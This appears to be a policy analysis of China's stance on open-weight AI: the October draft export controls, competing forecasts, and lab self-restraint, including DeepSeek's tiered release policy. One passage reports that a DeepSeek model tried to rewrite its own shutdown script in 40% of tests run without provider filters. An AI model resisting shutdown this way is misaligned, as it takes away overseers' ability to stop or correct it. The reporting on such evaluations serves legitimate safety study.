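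Several prominent scholars support some form of tiered regulation, including Zhang Huibin, the law professor who wants technology to carry Chinese rules abroad; Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of an unofficial model AI law; and Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute in Beijing. Huang Li, another scholar, would go further and create a government list of models that nobody may publish. The list would cover any model whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. The last criterion, read literally, would bar the release of almost every strong programming model, since finding flaws in code is part of programming.

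Cheung and Wang wrote in August that Beijing was "converging" on a tiered approach. This claim went beyond their evidence, which was mainly academic articles, the round table, the July talks and an explainer for a general audience from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV. They acknowledged that nothing had yet reached legislation. Two months later, the government produced a draft that resembled their forecast.

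### The October export list

On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Caixin's (财新网) *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models with more than 2 trillion parameters would need an export licence. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, is above that threshold.

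Yuyuan Tantian's two other thresholds are a ranking among the world's ten most capable models and the use of more than 10²⁶ calculations in training. The second is high. At six calculations per active parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, less than a fifth of the threshold.

Some of the rules depend on a model's training data or purpose. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most closely protected category in Chinese law, however small the model. It would also ban the export of high-performance agents for defence, core government work and critical infrastructure, and of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code. Companies would need a licence to export technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

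The exceptions make this less of a crackdown than it appears. *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (Wallstreetcn 华尔街见闻, 2026) reprints answers in which the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson explained how the rules would treat a model in the restricted group.

| What the company does with the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
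| Puts a light version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The controls would not cover models that companies have already published. The spokesperson said companies could in most cases export new open releases as soon as they had filed.

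Under the draft, a lab would need Beijing's permission to install a restricted model in one foreign ministry's data centre, but would normally need only to make a filing to publish the same model to the whole world. If officials mainly feared that strong models could reach the wrong people, one would expect the stricter rule to apply to open release. The draft makes more sense as a way to control the transfer of closed technology while keeping open release easy.

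Even with automatic licensing, the ministry would learn of a release before it happened, and it could later remove the exception for open models. It told reporters that it would adjust the list as technology changes. The draft therefore includes much of Chen Bing's second tier but omits the security assessment for open releases.

The ministries called for comments by 15 November and don't appear to have published a final list by early December. Since 16 October, companies have temporarily had to register before transferring or licensing a listed technology abroad, telling the ministry who will receive it, in which country and for what use. A lab that lets anyone download its model would seem unable to name the recipients or their countries. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. On 4 November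 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is presumably well above the 2-trillion line.

### Has tiered governance become law?

No Chinese law in force in early December sorts models into tiers and determines which ones a lab may publish. The internet regulator issued a new AI governance framework in September that lists "loss of control" as a core risk, but Martin describes it as guidance. The planning agency, the NDRC, said on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to Phoenix's November article *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Any resulting law could still treat open weights strictly or leniently.

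The Communist Party sounds more alarmed about AI than it used to. In November its theoretical journal, Qiushi, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to a November post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

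If the leadership shares the fear of losing control expressed in Qiushi, open weights become harder to defend, because a developer can shut down a model it hosts but not every copy of one it has published. But an article in a theoretical journal can prepare officials for a policy without committing anyone to it, and the same fear would also justify limits on closed models.

### Webster's case against predicting a crackdown

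Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, people have been predicting that Beijing would stop Chinese companies from releasing open models, but the releases have continued. Beijing can stop a company from publishing a model, by law or by other means, so Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk.

Webster doubts that Beijing would change its mind because dissidents used open models to organise against the Party, though many people expect a political trigger of this kind. Chinese internet platforms check users' identities several times over and monitor what they write, so anyone who used a model to reach large numbers of people in China would probably be traceable. The models also contain some political restrictions, and the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

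Webster considers a cyber threat to China a more plausible trigger. When he wrote in August, he could point to a joint American and British government analysis that rated top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive hacking. That analysis has since become less reassuring. By September, Z.ai's newest model could roughly match Mythos Preview at building attack tools, and in October Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better than its predecessor on a hacking test.

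Beijing responded with a licensing list that lets most open releases through. This fits Webster's claim that the policy is unsettled, but it also shows the limits of his inference from past releases. Officials tolerated K3 in July, but they might judge a model with stronger hacking skills differently.

### CNAS's case that the door is closing

CNAS expects the balance to shift towards control. Its July article, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, argues that nobody has a reliable way to measure dangerous capabilities, so regulators will sometimes misjudge a model. They can correct the mistake if the model is closed, but an open model that passes a flawed test spreads around the world, and criminals can adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design.

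In October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS described the draft export controls in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's longstanding support for open weights. The shift is only potential because the draft gives Beijing a new way to stop releases but exempts models already online and promises quick approval for most new ones. The July options had gone as far as a ban on publication. Officials consulted leading companies before issuing the October draft, and two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that it reflected many of the companies' concerns.

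Yuyuan Tantian responds to CNAS's point about measurement. Training a top model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer. Open weights let universities, small companies and governments run those tests themselves instead of trusting the company that made the model. This is a good argument for openness in general, but it doesn't prevent a dangerous release. Outsiders usually get the weights on the day of publication, so by the time they find something alarming, the model is already available to everyone else.

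Webster and CNAS agree that openness and security are in tension. They disagree mostly about whether the outcome is predictable. It may depend on whether someone uses a Chinese open model in a serious attack before testing improves. An attack on a Chinese target would probably matter most.

### What have the labs held back?

While the government consulted, the labs set limits of their own, in three different ways.

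Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's October article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is good at programming in general can evidently do a lot of hacking without training on such material. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in.

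Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but did not publish its weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Security may have been one reason. But Alibaba has closed and reopened its top models before, apparently for commercial reasons, so its decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is weak evidence of pressure from Beijing.

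DeepSeek published a 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website on 3 December. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It requires a separate approval for publishing a model's weights, and before granting that approval, the company will test the model without the filters that run on its own servers.

DeepSeek commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI (安远AI) to evaluate its V4 Pro model, Phoenix reports, and the results came out on 25 November. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, from ChinaTechNews, says a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards, compared with 12% with filters active. People who run the weights themselves get the model without those safeguards.

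DeepSeek puts each model in one of three tiers, and does so separately for each of the four risks.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | Matches or beats the strongest open model, but is below leading closed ones | Analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, testing without filters, consideration of a gradual release, and approval by an ethics committee |
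| L3 | Matches or beats leading closed models | As a rule no release, unless the analysis shows a documented margin of safety; committee approval |

If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Phoenix Technology's (凤凰网科技) *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek's tiers resemble Chen Bing's, but a model's tier in DeepSeek's system depends on what other companies have already released. If Moonshot publishes a model that is better at hacking, DeepSeek's next model may drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. This makes some sense, since a second dangerous model adds less danger once the first is available. But it also means that a careless release by one lab would loosen the rules for DeepSeek, and possibly for others with similar policies.

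The relative standard also limits how often L3 will apply. As long as DeepSeek stays behind the leading closed models in all four areas, it can publish under the rules for L1 and L2. The rules would restrict it most if it caught up with Anthropic or OpenAI, which might happen in a single area, such as hacking, before it happened overall.

DeepSeek's own employees will apply these rules. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. The policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing its full safety analysis of an L3 model. Writing for the business outlet Yicai, Liu (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*) notes that nobody yet knows how strictly AI companies will keep such promises when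 safety conflicts with revenue.

DeepSeek's policy aims to manage the risks of releasing models while keeping the benefits, according to the summary reported by Beijing News (新京报). It is not an announcement that DeepSeek will stop releasing open models, and nothing in these accounts shows that the government asked for it. But DeepSeek now has a procedure for keeping a model closed, and Beijing could use it informally by telling the committee its views.

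### What would partial closure mean for countries promised shared technology?

The most likely change is that labs will keep publishing good models but sell their best ones only through their own services. Countries would keep any models they had already downloaded. Most projects that have helped people in poorer countries, such as farming advice in Ugandan languages, use models far too small to reach the thresholds in the October draft.

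A ministry that needed the newest model would lose more. It could still buy access to a hosted version, which the draft does not restrict, but it could no longer control its data, freely retrain the model or choose who hosts it. Sharma's warning in Lawfare about "trading access today for dependency tomorrow" would fit this situation much better than the present one.

The ministry could instead ask the lab to install the closed model on the ministry's own servers. Under the draft, only this route would require an ordinary export licence for a restricted model, so Beijing would decide who could use it. Xinhua quotes the spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry as promising "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and making rules together. The spokesperson also said China supported the Global South in closing the AI gap.

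Governments that join WAICO might therefore get closed models more easily than those that don't. The spokesperson said the revision targets no particular country, and China has said that any willing government may join. But membership is a political choice, and the draft would attach a benefit to it. So far the benefit is small because anyone can download most of the strongest Chinese models, but it would grow if labs kept more of them closed.

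State media openly connect the export rules with influence, though they emphasise rules more than access. Yuyuan Tantian writes that China will have a greater institutional say in the global contest over technology once more international bodies recognise or adopt its standards for controlling technology exports. It contrasts these standards with an American plan from January 2025, since withdrawn, that would have sorted countries by how much Washington trusted them. The contrast will hold only if Beijing licenses closed models to members and non-members on the same terms.

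A lab could keep its strongest model closed without breaking any pledge Xi made in Shanghai. Governments that took the speeches as a promise of permanent access to the best Chinese AI have no agreement entitling them to the next release.
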